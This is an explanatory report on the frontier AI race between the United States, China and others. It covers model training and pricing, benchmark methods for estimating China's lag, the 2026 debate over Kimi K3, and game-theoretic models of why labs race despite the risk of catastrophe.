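# Frontier AI models and the market race among the United States, China and other nations

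## What is the race about, and who is in it?

The AI race is the competition to build the most capable general-purpose AI models, meaning software that can answer questions, write programs, analyse documents and carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. A few American companies and several dozen Chinese ones are competing. Both countries' governments are also involved because they treat the outcome as a matter of national power.

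A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given date. The term is relative, so a model can stop being a frontier model without changing. In July 2026 the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis ranked Kimi K3, from the Beijing start-up Moonshot AI, third in the world. By mid-September it had fallen to ninth behind newer models, most of them American, according to ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026). Companies that train their own frontier or near-frontier models are called developers, or labs.

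### How a model is made

Such a model is a mathematical function with an enormous number of adjustable values, called parameters or weights. It takes in text as tokens, units that are often a word or part of a word, and gives a probability for each possible next token.

Pretraining sets the weights. The developer's software feeds in text, compares the model's prediction with the token that came next, and adjusts the weights slightly to make the right token more probable. It repeats this over trillions of tokens. By a common rule of thumb, this takes six arithmetic operations per parameter per token. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in December 2024, uses about 37 billion parameters per token and was pretrained on 14.8 trillion tokens, or roughly 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. That took nearly two months on 2,048 specialised chips.

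The result, a base model, can continue any text but makes a poor assistant, so developers train it further on example answers. They also use reinforcement learning, in which the model makes many attempts at a task and the training strengthens whatever led to the better ones. Some developers use distillation, training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Elon Musk described several stages of training for Grok 4.5, a model from his company xAI. According to IANS's *Grok 4.5 enters private testing at SpaceX, Tesla* (2026), he said xAI began with a base model of 1.5 trillion parameters, added training on data from the coding assistant Cursor, and was still running reinforcement learning while SpaceX and Tesla tested the model.

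After training a model, the developer has to run it for customers. This takes about two operations per active parameter for each token, far less than training, but the developer pays for it with every request, so the total cost grows with the number of users. A larger model therefore needs more computation both to train and to run. When xAI finished that 1.5-trillion-parameter base model, the model answering users on Musk's social network X was a third as large.

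Each of these steps uses compute, which consists of chips, data centres and electricity. Most spending on compute is capital expenditure, or spending on long-lived assets, which a company must commit to before it knows what customers will pay.

### How developers earn money

Most leading American models are closed, meaning customers can use them only through the developer's service or a licensed partner's. DW's *US-China AI rivalry heats up as Chinese models gain ground* (2026) lists the sources of income as subscriptions, business licences and charges per token. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) gives a price of $8 per million tokens the model reads and $40 per million it writes. At those prices, a job that reads 200,000 tokens and writes 20,000 would cost $2.40. The same job would cost 60 cents on GPT-6.2 Sol, OpenAI's model for everyday work, at the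 prices reported in Willison's *GPT‑6.2 Astra and GPT‑6.2 Sol* (2026).

Keeping a model closed also lets the developer decide who gets which version. Anthropic's Fable and Mythos, for example, are the same underlying model. Fable has safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology and is available to everyone, while organisations must apply for access to Mythos.

An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Its developer can still charge for running it as a service, but so can any rival with enough chips. A customer with its own servers may pay the developer nothing. Many leading Chinese developers release models this way.

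### How people keep score

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks on which testers score and compare models. Other rankings come from head-to-head comparisons, in which people see two answers and choose the better one. These produce an Elo score, a rating borrowed from chess, where only the difference between two scores matters. If model A has rating R_A and model B has R_B, the chance that A wins is

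1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)).

A model with a 100-point lead wins about 64% of the time, whether the scores are 1,100 and 1,000 or 1,500 and 1,400, so a model that scores 1,500 is not "7% better" than one that scores 1,400. To measure the gap between countries, analysts often prefer the capability lag, the number of months a follower takes to match a level of ability after a leading model reaches it.

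### From ChatGPT to DeepSeek

On 7 October 2022 the United States imposed export controls, legal limits on selling advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November, so the commercial and national contests both sped up that autumn. In March 2023 OpenAI released GPT-4, Anthropic launched its first Claude, and Baidu, the Chinese search company, showed its Ernie Bot. Meta released the weights of its Llama models that year, and Google released Gemini in December. By April 2024 the Chinese government had approved 117 generative models for public use.

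In September 2024 OpenAI previewed o1, a "reasoning" model trained with reinforcement learning to write out a long chain of intermediate steps before answering. This training raised its scores in mathematics and programming. OpenAI kept the raw steps and most of the method secret.

DeepSeek, which grew out of a side project at a Chinese hedge fund, matched much of this within about four months. It released V3 on 26 December 2024 and the reasoning model R1 on 20 January 2025 (DeepSeek, 2026). DeepSeek reported that R1 scored 79.8% on the AIME, a hard American school mathematics contest, compared with 79.2% for o1. R1 trailed o1 on a set of graduate-level science questions, 71.5% to 75.7%.

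Researchers were as interested in DeepSeek's method as in its scores. For an experimental version, R1-Zero, DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning directly to the V3 base model. It used automatic checks of the final answer and format, with no human-written solutions. The AIME score rose from 15.6% to 71.0% during training. R1-Zero's output was hard to read and mixed languages, so for R1 DeepSeek added a first round of training on curated examples. It then published the method and the weights, and charged $2.19 per million output tokens, compared with $60 for OpenAI's o1.

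The widely reported training cost of about $5.6 million, usually attributed to R1, is for DeepSeek's V3 model. DeepSeek's technical report on V3 multiplies 2.788 million chip-hours by an assumed rent of $2 an hour. The figure covers only the final training run: pretraining, a stage to let the model handle longer texts, and a small amount of further training. It excludes salaries, the price of buying the chips and, as the report states, earlier research and trial runs on the model's design, methods and data. DeepSeek later put the cost of the extra training that turned V3 into R1 at $294,000, again at rental rates. The $5.6 million may well be accurate for one run, but it isn't comparable to an American company's yearly budget.

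On Monday 27 January, with DeepSeek's app at the top of Apple's American download chart, shares in the chip designer Nvidia fell 17%. The company lost nearly $600 billion of market value, at that time the largest one-day loss any company had suffered. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) puts the total loss across American technology stocks at $1 trillion. Investors sold because they reasoned that if good models needed as few chips as DeepSeek had used, the industry had ordered far too many. Others replied that cheaper models would find more uses and so need more chips in total, and Nvidia's shares were back at record highs by that summer. DeepSeek's R1 model showed only that a Chinese developer under export controls could quickly reproduce a leading American technique and sell the result for much less.

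### The field in December 2026

Gul names only a few American companies in the race. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI exist to build models, while Google, Meta, Amazon and Nvidia started in other businesses. In Gul's view, only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google really compete at the frontier.

Anthropic released its newest models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, on 9 November. OpenAI followed on 17 November with GPT-6.2 Astra and the cheaper Sol. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents Astra as its frontier model for the hardest projects. Google had fallen behind. Mills (2026), in *Google unveils long-awaited Gemini 4*, describes a long gap at the top of Google's range, which ended on 30 September when the company gave Gemini 4 Argon to a small group of cybersecurity partners. Gemini 4 Carbon followed on 28 October and opened to the public on 10 November. Kavukcuoglu (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon*,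 calls it the company's strongest model. Google added a lower-priced version, Neon, on 18 November.

xAI, Meta and Amazon are behind these three. xAI is now part of SpaceX, and its latest release is Grok 4.7 (Deutscher, *SpaceX launches Grok 4.7 with long-horizon processing, safety upgrades*, 2026). Musk has talked about Grok 4.8 since September, but it had not come out by early December. Meta launched its Muse Wonder models on 12 October. The claim that they compete at the frontier is Meta's own, as Fried notes in *Meta unveils new frontier-class AI models to compete with OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). Amazon also trains models, but it matters at least as much to the race as a seller of computing power and an investor in Anthropic.

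China has no such short list. Gul counts dozens of companies with competitive models, and their origins are all over the place:

- **DeepSeek** released the official version of its V4 Pro on 13 August, hoping to regain ground from domestic rivals, as AsiaOne's *DeepSeek releases official V4 Pro model as it steps up expansion* (2026) reported.
- **Moonshot AI** makes the Kimi models.
- **Z.ai** came out of Tsinghua University and released GLM-5.3 in August.
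- **Alibaba**, the online retail and cloud company, previewed Qwen3.8-Max in July.
- **ByteDance**, the company behind TikTok, makes the video generator Seedance. It paused the global launch after Hollywood studios threatened to sue.
- **MiniMax**, a Shanghai start-up, has its own model family, as do Tencent, Baidu, Huawei and others.
- **Xiaomi**, which sells phones and household devices, started its MiMo series in 2025. Within a year MiMo accounted for nearly a fifth of the tokens passing through OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models.
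- **Meituan**, a food-delivery company, released LongCat 2.0 in June 2026 and reached OpenRouter's top three that month. It trained the model entirely on Chinese chips.

The OpenRouter figures count traffic through only one marketplace, so they leave out direct use of ChatGPT or Claude. They show that a newcomer can find users quickly, but not that its model is among the best.

Gul argues that having so many companies makes China's position resilient, since one or two can fail without taking the country off the frontier. That seems right, but it also divides chips and engineers among dozens of firms. An American developer with a large share of its country's compute can attempt a training run too large for any one of them.

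The best-known developer outside the United States and China is Mistral, a Paris company founded in 2023. Many governments outside those two countries want sovereign AI, meaning models or compute that no foreign government or company can cut off.

### Three contests under one word

"The race" may mean a contest between companies, a contest between countries, or the pursuit of superintelligence. Each has a different prize and different ways to win.

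Companies compete for customers, and a rival's nationality makes little difference. Anthropic cut the price of its top model by a fifth in November. Eight days later, OpenAI released Astra at the same price as Anthropic's model, also a fifth below Astra's predecessor. DeepSeek competes with Moonshot and Alibaba as well as OpenAI.

Countries are competing for security, wealth and influence. In a 2017 plan, China declared AI a focus of international competition and aimed to lead the world by 2030. Its more recent targets concern use, and a policy of August 2025 aims for AI agents and smart devices to reach a penetration rate above 70% by 2027. The United States puts more weight on having the best model. DW reports that it believes whoever controls the most advanced systems will probably dominate militarily and economically, though this is a forecast that nobody has measured. Governments have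 also begun to examine the models themselves, the United States through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and Britain through the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI).

Superintelligence usually means AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. People who take the pursuit seriously often argue that a system able to improve its own successors could turn a lead of months into a permanent one. There is no agreed test for whether a system is superintelligent, and companies use the word loosely. Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) calls the new models "a major leap toward personal superintelligence", on a page whose headline features are remembering what matters to the user and continuing to work on the user's tasks.

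The same event can count differently in each contest. If a bank switches from OpenAI to Anthropic, Anthropic gains a customer but the position of the United States doesn't change. If an American start-up downloads R1 and runs it on its own servers, OpenAI may lose a sale while the American economy gets a cheap tool. LongCat 2.0 probably took few customers from Anthropic, but a capable model trained without Nvidia chips matters a good deal to a government that relies on chip controls. A developer could also reach superintelligence with a model it never sells.

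## How far behind the United States is China?

Estimates of the gap in 2026 ranged from none to eight months or more. State of AI's *Could China Take The Frontier AI Lead?* reports that Stanford University's yearly AI Index found the gap had "effectively closed". That spring, CAISI tested DeepSeek's best model and put it about eight months behind the American frontier. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reports that David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, put the gap at six to nine months in June. In August, Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, wrote to the Commerce Secretary that it might be three to six months.

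Estimates of the gap differ mostly because the sources measured different things, though Chinese models also improved during the year. Stanford counted which models' answers people preferred. CAISI counted the hard tasks a model could complete, then worked out how long ago an American model had done as well.

### Counting votes

Stanford's figure comes from Arena, a website that ranks models by users' votes in head-to-head comparisons. Fortune (2026) reports that in May 2023 OpenAI's GPT-4 had more than 1,300 Arena points and the best Chinese model had fewer than 1,000. By March 2026 Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had 1,503 and ByteDance's Dola-Seed 2.0 had 1,464. The US lead had shrunk to 39 points, which the AI Index gave as 2.7%.

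These are Elo scores, so the 39 points convert into a share of votes:

1 / (1 + 10^(−39/400)) ≈ 0.56

Users would prefer the American model about 56 times in 100, down from at least 85 in 2023, when the gap was 300 points or more.

The 2.7% lead is 39 points divided by 1,464, and it is meaningless because an Elo scale has no natural zero. If Arena added 1,000 points to every model's score, the American lead would fall to 1.6%, and if it subtracted 1,000, the lead would rise to 8.4%. Neither change would affect the votes, the rankings or the 56% win rate.

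Votes are also a weak measure of frontier capability. Any good model can handle many everyday requests, and on those voters choose between answers by style. Two models can split the vote almost evenly even when one is far better at work that few voters ask for or could check.

Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 6% in June, down from 9% in May and an average of 10% to 15% over the previous twelve months, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). A percentage of tasks solved at least has a true zero, but the gap between two such scores shrinks as both approach 100%, even if the leader is pulling away on harder tasks. The gap also can't be converted into months without more information.

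### Putting many tests on one scale

The *Epoch Capabilities Index*, from the research organisation Epoch AI, combines many benchmarks into a single scale to avoid depending on any one test. It gives each model a number for its capability, and each benchmark one number for its difficulty and another for how sharply scores on it rise as models improve. A statistical procedure finds the values that best predict all the observed scores, so two models can be compared even if they didn't take all the same tests.

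On this index, every frontier model since 2023 has been American. Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, according to Epoch AI, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months.

Estimates of the gap in months are imprecise. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released on 20 April 2026, scored 151.6 in Epoch AI's data. It was five months behind if compared with Google's Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025, 153.5), but more than eight months behind if compared with OpenAI's GPT-5 (August 2025, 150.0). The score is also uncertain. Epoch AI's interval for Kimi K2.6 runs from 148 to 159, a difference equal to about nine months of frontier progress at the rate of 14 points a year that Epoch AI estimates for the period since late 2024.

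Discussions of the gap often cite a second Epoch figure, four months. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) compares open-weight with closed models since January 2026. An earlier Epoch analysis, from October 2025, found a lag of three months. The four-month figure is relevant to China because the strongest open-weight models are mostly Chinese, but it compares open-weight and closed models rather than countries, and it covers a much shorter period than the seven-month average.

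Edwards and Emberson also put the gap at eight index points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. OpenAI released those models more than eight months apart, and at 14 points a year, an eight-point gain would take about seven months. The four-month and eight-point figures can both be correct, because one averages the gap in time and the other averages the gap in score, and scores rise in jumps as new models come out. But the four-month figure makes the gap sound much smaller.

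### How CAISI got eight months

CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April, four months before DeepSeek released the official version. It proceeded in four steps:

1. It fixed its set of tests in advance. They covered cybersecurity, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics.
2. It ran V4 Pro on rented servers with DeepSeek's recommended settings, and gave every model the same agent software and limits on tokens. To check that its set-up hadn't handicapped the model, it reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores.
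3. It combined results from 16 benchmarks and 35 models, and estimated an ability for every model and a difficulty for every task.
4. It plotted the abilities against release dates, drew a trend line through each country's best models, and read off the distance between the lines in months.

The third step borrows from item response theory, which examiners use to work out how able students are and how hard the questions were. If model i has ability θᵢ and task j has difficulty δⱼ, the chance that the model solves the task is

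p = σ(θᵢ − δⱼ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

A model whose ability equals the task's difficulty succeeds half the time. One unit of extra ability raises that to 73%. The formula can also be written in odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure:

p / (1 − p) = e^(θᵢ − δⱼ)

Dividing one model's odds by another's makes the difficulty cancel out. What remains, e^(θ_A − θ_B), depends only on the two models, so the better one has the same advantage in odds on every task. CAISI stretches the scale so that 400 points mean ten times the odds, as in Elo. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and V4 Pro 800, each give or take 28. The gap of 460 points comes to

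10^(460/400) ≈ 14 times the odds.

The 460-point gap predicts that GPT-5.5 will succeed about 93% of the time on a task that V4 Pro solves half the time. On a task that V4 Pro solves 10% of the time, the prediction for GPT-5.5 is about 60%. On one that V4 Pro solves 95% of the time, it is above 99%, so the two models look almost equal on easy tasks. The 460 points can't be compared with Arena's 39, though both use the same curve, because the first is based on solving tasks and the second on winning votes.

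The individual results follow this pattern fairly well:

| Test | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| PortBench: rewriting programs in another language (private) | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| ARC-AGI-2: abstract puzzles (semi-private set) | 79% | 63% | 46% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond: cybersecurity challenges | 71% | 46% | 32% |
| SWE-Bench Verified: fixing faults in real software | 81% | 79% | 74% |
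| GPQA-Diamond: graduate-level science | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| OTIS-AIME 2025: school competition mathematics | 100% | 92% | 97% |

The first two are held-out tests, whose questions are not public, so a developer can't easily have trained on them. V4 Pro did much worse on them than on the well-known public tests in the lower half of the table.

On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose for its own report, V4 Pro was about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were roughly two months old. On CAISI's benchmarks, it was level with GPT-5, which was eight months old. The choice of benchmarks therefore changes the estimated gap by about six months.

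CAISI's choice is also open to objection. CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, whose Secretary, Howard Lutnick, said "American AI dominates" when it published its first evaluation of DeepSeek, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. Outsiders can't rerun PortBench, which CAISI built and keeps private. CAISI also weights each domain equally, although abstract reasoning and cybersecurity have only one test each among the nine it lists for V4 Pro. One set of abstract reasoning puzzles therefore counts as much as all three mathematics tests combined, and V4 Pro did best in mathematics.

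CAISI responds that it committed to the suite beforehand and didn't select tests by their results. That rules out one kind of bias, but it doesn't establish that five equally weighted domains are the right definition of capability. A buyer who wanted a mathematics tutor could reasonably conclude that there was hardly any gap. The results on held-out tests are harder to dismiss. Claude Opus 4.6, supposedly V4 Pro's equal, beat it there by 16 and 17 percentage points.

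In May The Decoder reported CAISI's findings as evidence that the gap was widening, but CAISI's next evaluation suggested that it was narrowing. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the Chinese model, released on 16 June, had about the same overall capability as GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, a gap of six months. However, CAISI had changed its tests. The new assessment used 15 benchmarks and left out abstract reasoning, one of V4 Pro's weak points, so some of the apparent narrowing may come from the change. GLM-5.2's mathematics scores also depended on a prompt that Z.ai supplied, and were 5% to 10% lower without it.

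### The argument over Kimi K3

On 16 July 2026 Moonshot announced Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, and later released the weights under its own licence. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) said the model had reset the race overnight. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, wrote that China had caught up and that the usual estimate of a six-to-eight-month gap no longer held. The headline of Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*, which quotes him, put the remaining gap at a couple of weeks.

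Two rankings supported this. In the Artificial Analysis ranking, only Anthropic's Fable 5, then 37 days old, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, then seven days old, stood above K3. K3 was also the first Chinese model to lead Arena's contest for building web pages. The Decoder reported scores of 1,679 for K3 and 1,631 for Fable 5, a gap that means K3 would win about 57% of votes between the two.

The same article reports a much worse result in mathematics. K3 solved about 39% of the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of expert-level problems, while some OpenAI and Anthropic models solved nearly 90%.

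The most detailed reply came from the blogger scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*. Moonshot had published K3's scores on 35 benchmarks. K3 beat GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of them and Fable 5 on 12, so Fable 5 was ahead on most of the list, even though Moonshot chose it. The list was also lopsided, with 24 benchmarks testing vision or work as an agent and none testing cybersecurity, biology or long documents.

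scaling01 then measured K3's lag on two indexes. On the one from Artificial Analysis, which gives 58% of its weight to agent tasks and short programming problems, K3 was 1.2 to 1.6 months behind. Epoch had not yet published a full score, so scaling01 estimated one from early results, and got 155.5. On that scale K3 was 4.4 to 5.3 months behind. The index from Artificial Analysis may be the better guide to everyday usefulness, as scaling01 allows, but it makes no correction for how hard each test is. The trend lines, which smooth out individual releases, gave longer lags of 2.9 and 6.1 months.

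Another blogger, thezvi, gave a similar estimate in *On Kimi K3*: a lag of at least four months, with a best guess of six. He also expected K3 to be less impressive in practice than on benchmarks, partly because its published scores came from running it at maximum effort, which uses many more tokens.

K3 had caught up in some kinds of programming, the area most developers noticed first, but it was months behind overall and far behind in advanced mathematics.

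There was little official measurement of the gap at this point. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found Kimi K3 significantly less capable than the best American models in cyber, but did not estimate China's overall lag. In his August letter, Khanna asked the Commerce Secretary to explain press reports that CAISI had been blocked from publishing assessments of models.

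### Looking back and looking forward

Nearly all these figures measure how long ago the United States reached China's current level. A government may care more about how long China will take to match today's best American model, and that can be a quite different length of time.

Suppose the American frontier is g points ahead and rises by u points a year, while the Chinese frontier rises by c. If both follow straight lines, then

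backward lag = g / u, and forward lag = g / c.

The backward lag is the time since American models had the score that Chinese models have now, and the forward lag is the time Chinese models will need to reach the current American score. The two are equal only if both countries improve at the same speed. With a gap of seven points and an American pace of 14 points a year, the backward lag is six months. If Chinese models gain only ten points a year, the forward lag is more than eight months.

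Under the first formula, the backward lag can shrink while the gap in ability grows if the American frontier speeds up. When the frontier advances 28 points a year, a ten-point gap equals a lag of just over four months. thezvi made this point about K3, writing that the lag was fewer months than before, "but the months are denser now".

For K3, scaling01's answers to the two questions were several months apart. Looking back, he found a lag of about five months. To look ahead, he used Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had given to selected organisations on 7 April, and estimated its score at 161. The general Chinese trend would reach that score in March 2027, eleven months after Mythos Preview. The steeper individual trends of Moonshot and Z.ai would reach it in late December 2026, after about eight and a half to nine months. These are extrapolations from a handful of models, and scaling01's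 range for the general trend ran from nearly nine months to more than 14.

Unreleased models affect the two measures differently. Anthropic's staff were using a version of Mythos Preview by 24 February, six weeks before outsiders could. If American developers generally have their models that long before release, the United States reached K3's level earlier than a comparison of public release dates would show, which adds some weeks to the backward lag. Chinese developers also finish models before releasing them, which offsets part of the increase. scaling01 guessed that more thorough American testing adds about a month to the true gap.

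The forward lag can grow by much more, because an unreleased model raises the level China has to match by an amount nobody outside the company knows. In July, scaling01 thought that Anthropic and OpenAI were holding back Fable 5.1 and GPT-6, and that nobody would have talked of China catching up if those models had been public. He was guessing about models he hadn't seen, but both had appeared by the autumn, so part of his guess can be checked.

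### From October to December 2026

Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives Epoch scores of 166 for GPT-6 Astra, 164 for Fable 5.1 and 162 for GPT-5.6 Sol. If scaling01's estimate for K3 is about right, K3 was more than ten points behind GPT-6 Astra, or nine months at the usual gain of 14 points a year. The same calculation against GPT-5.6 Sol, the best of the three that was public in July, gives a gap of five and a half months. The new American models therefore widened the gap somewhat, though hardly enough to put them in a separate class.

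This calculation is rough. It relies on an outsider's estimate for K3, and Epoch's scores for the same model can shift by a point or two when it updates the index. It also leaves out every Chinese model released after July, as well as the American models Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November.

China Daily, a Chinese state newspaper, reported the opposite trend on 9 October in *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), putting the gap at around 3%, the lowest on record. As with the other percentages, this figure could be accurate even if China is many months behind.

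By late November, most of the news pointed to a wider gap. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) reported that Z.ai had planned to release its next flagship, GLM-5.5, that month but might delay it until the first quarter of 2027 or later. Moonshot expected the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it lost access to computing power abroad. The newspaper's unnamed sources blamed American measures against distillation and new restrictions on chips. *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (The News International, 2026) concluded that these measures threatened to widen the performance gap, and *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) warned of a lag of up to nine months.

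These forecasts and reports of delay are not new measurements of ability, but delay matters because a country's backward lag grows by a month for every month it releases nothing better. On 23 November Z.ai released a smaller model, GLM-5.4, and said it performed as well as models with two to three trillion parameters. If that means only the level of Kimi K3, American models had passed that level in February or March, about nine months earlier. The lag is shorter if GLM-5.4 is better than K3. The delay to GLM-5.5 also makes scaling01's end-of-December date for Z.ai look optimistic.

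Some leading Chinese developers had been cautious all along. At a summit in Beijing, Tang Jie of Z.ai warned that the gap might be widening. Justin Lin, then head of Alibaba's Qwen models, saw an under 20% chance that a Chinese company would overtake OpenAI or Anthropic within three to five years, according to The Decoder's *Chinese AI industry admits US remains ahead for now*.

As of early December, the best public Chinese models appear to be six to nine months behind the best public American ones overall, with a smaller gap in everyday programming and a larger one in advanced mathematics. The six-month figure is the gap in the summer according to CAISI's last general test and scaling01's trend line, and the nine-month figure comes from the rough calculations above.

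Even an exact estimate of the gap would apply only while both countries keep advancing. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, argue that anyone considering a slowdown needs to know how the gap would change if American companies slowed down. They separate what Chinese developers can do with their own chips, people and data from what they get from the United States, for instance by training on American models' answers. A slower American frontier would slow China too if the American contribution is large, but if it is small, China would close a six-month gap in about six months.

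## Why do developers race even when they think it is dangerous?

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for slower frontier development so that safety research could catch up. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) recount in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk soon voiced support. In November Anthropic and OpenAI each released stronger models. A company can sincerely want everyone to slow down but keep releasing stronger models because it expects to lose if it slows down alone. Researchers have built mathematical models of this situation to work out when it leads to a race and how dangerous the race becomes.

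### Cutting corners to finish first

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early model in which n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and picks a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s finishes first. Its AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

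A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the "enmity" between teams. At e = 1, losing to a rival is as bad for a team as a disaster. The larger μ is, the more the race depends on skill rather than on skimping on safety.

Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team cuts its precautions by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. But the team would have won 1/n of the time anyway, and in those cases it has added ε to the risk of disaster. The gain and the loss balance when

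se/μ = 1/n, which gives s = μ/(en),

or complete safety if that comes to more than 1. This is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team gains by departing alone. With μ = 2 and e = 1, two teams take full precautions and there is no risk of disaster. Five teams choose s = 0.4, and the risk is 60%.

The risk of disaster also rises as teams learn more about their own and each other's capabilities. For the same two teams, the formulas give a 33% risk if each team knows only its own capability and 42% if each also knows the other's. A leader who can see a rival close behind has to cut precautions to stay in front, while a team that knows neither team's capability has no reason to think the race is close.

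Both results have exceptions. When teams know only their own capability and skill matters a lot, adding teams lowers the risk, because only weak teams skimp on safety and a weak team rarely beats many rivals. When enmity is low and skill matters little, it can be safer for teams to know each other's capabilities than to know only their own.

Each team in this model chooses only once, so no team can slow down in response to a rival slowing down. The model also doesn't represent time, so it can't be used to estimate what a month of delay would be worth.

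### The price of one more month

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) adds time to the analysis by modeling a "takeoff period", which starts with AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and ends with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, each lab chooses what share of its compute to spend on making models more capable. Another 5% goes to safety research, and the rest serves customers. A catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of all of them.

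Delay has two effects on the danger. Safety researchers have longer to learn before each new level of capability arrives, but everyone also spends more months living with dangerous models. In Gan's baseline the first effect is larger. Gan calls the net benefit the value of a month, V, meaning the amount by which one more month of delay cuts cumulative hazard, the monthly risks added up over the whole period. (A cumulative hazard of H is a probability of catastrophe of 1 − e^(−H).)

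A lab's payoff is

U = e^(−H) × e^(−rT) × (Πp + B).

Here H is the industry's cumulative hazard, averaged over the labs' development paths, T is the month in which the lab finishes, and r is the monthly rate at which it discounts the future. Π is the prize for commercial leadership, p is the lab's chance of winning it, and B is what the lab keeps whether or not it wins. Each month of head start multiplies a lab's odds of beating a rival by e^κ, so κ measures how much being early matters.

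Now take one of N identical labs that could finish a month earlier:

1. **The cost.** Its haste adds V to the hazard on its own path. That path is one of N in the average, so industry hazard rises by V/N.
2. **The gain.** The payoff comes a month sooner, which is worth r. The lab's chance of winning also rises, by κ(N−1)/N². Multiplying by the prize and dividing by the value of the lab's stake, Π/N + B, turns this into a proportional gain of κ(N−1)π/N, where π = Π/(Π + NB) is the prize's share of the industry's total value.
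3. **The balance.** The lab stops speeding up when V/N = r + κ(N−1)π/N. Multiplying by N gives

V = Nr + κ(N−1)π.

This is the hurdle. A racing lab accepts one more month of delay only if the month cuts cumulative hazard by at least that much. For three labs, with r = 0.25% a month, κ = 0.075 and π = 0.5, it comes to

3 × 0.25% + 0.075 × 2 × 0.5 = 0.75% + 7.5% ≈ 8.3% a month.

If a common rule sets the same research share for every lab, some lab wins the prize however fast they all go, and the industry takes the whole hazard into account. The hurdle is then r, or 0.25%. All three labs would be better off if they accepted a delay that cut hazard by 5% together, but each would refuse it when racing alone.

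Gan's results for the baseline are:

| Case | Compute spent on capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two labs racing | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Three labs racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four labs racing | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| Three labs, prize unaffected by speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Three labs, common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
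| Common rule, at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

The hurdle is 5.0% a month for two labs and 10.6% for four. With more labs, each one takes into account a smaller part of the hazard it causes and has more rivals to take the prize from. Four labs hit the ceiling of 95% of compute, since the other 5% goes to safety. These figures assume that total hazard at a given research share doesn't depend on the number of labs. If each extra lab adds its own hazard instead, labs may race less hard as their number grows, but total risk still rises in every case Gan calculated, up to five labs.

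Compute doubles every six months in the model, so after 69 months the lab has nearly 3,000 times as much as it had at the start. Research has not completely halted even at a 0.06% share, because that share is now more compute than the lab's entire starting supply.

If one lab alone drops to the common-rule share, its two rivals cut their research only from 50% to 35% of compute, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. That is 27% of the reduction the common rule would achieve. If every lab instead raises its safety share from 5% to 25%, racing labs put all their remaining compute into capability research, and the risk falls only to 54%. For this reason, Gan expects that the White House accord of September 2026, which provides for safety audits but sets no speed limit, won't slow the race.

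Publishing everything would work as well as a common rule. If every lab published its capability findings in full and at once, no lab could get ahead, and each lab's research would advance the frontier they all share, so the hurdle would fall to r. Publishing this way is a much stricter condition than releasing open weights. DeepSeek published R1's method only when it released the finished model, so it had the method to itself while it was building R1. Gan also leaves out foreign rivals, who would read the findings too.

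### How much of this is built in

The 8.3% is calculated from judgments and assumptions rather than measured. The 18 months, the 75% and the three companies are judgments from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan assumed the discount rate, the growth of compute, the prize's share of value and the 50% research share, then chose κ so that three racing labs would pick exactly 50%. The calculation therefore shows how strong the contest must be if labs really race that fast, but it can't show that they do.

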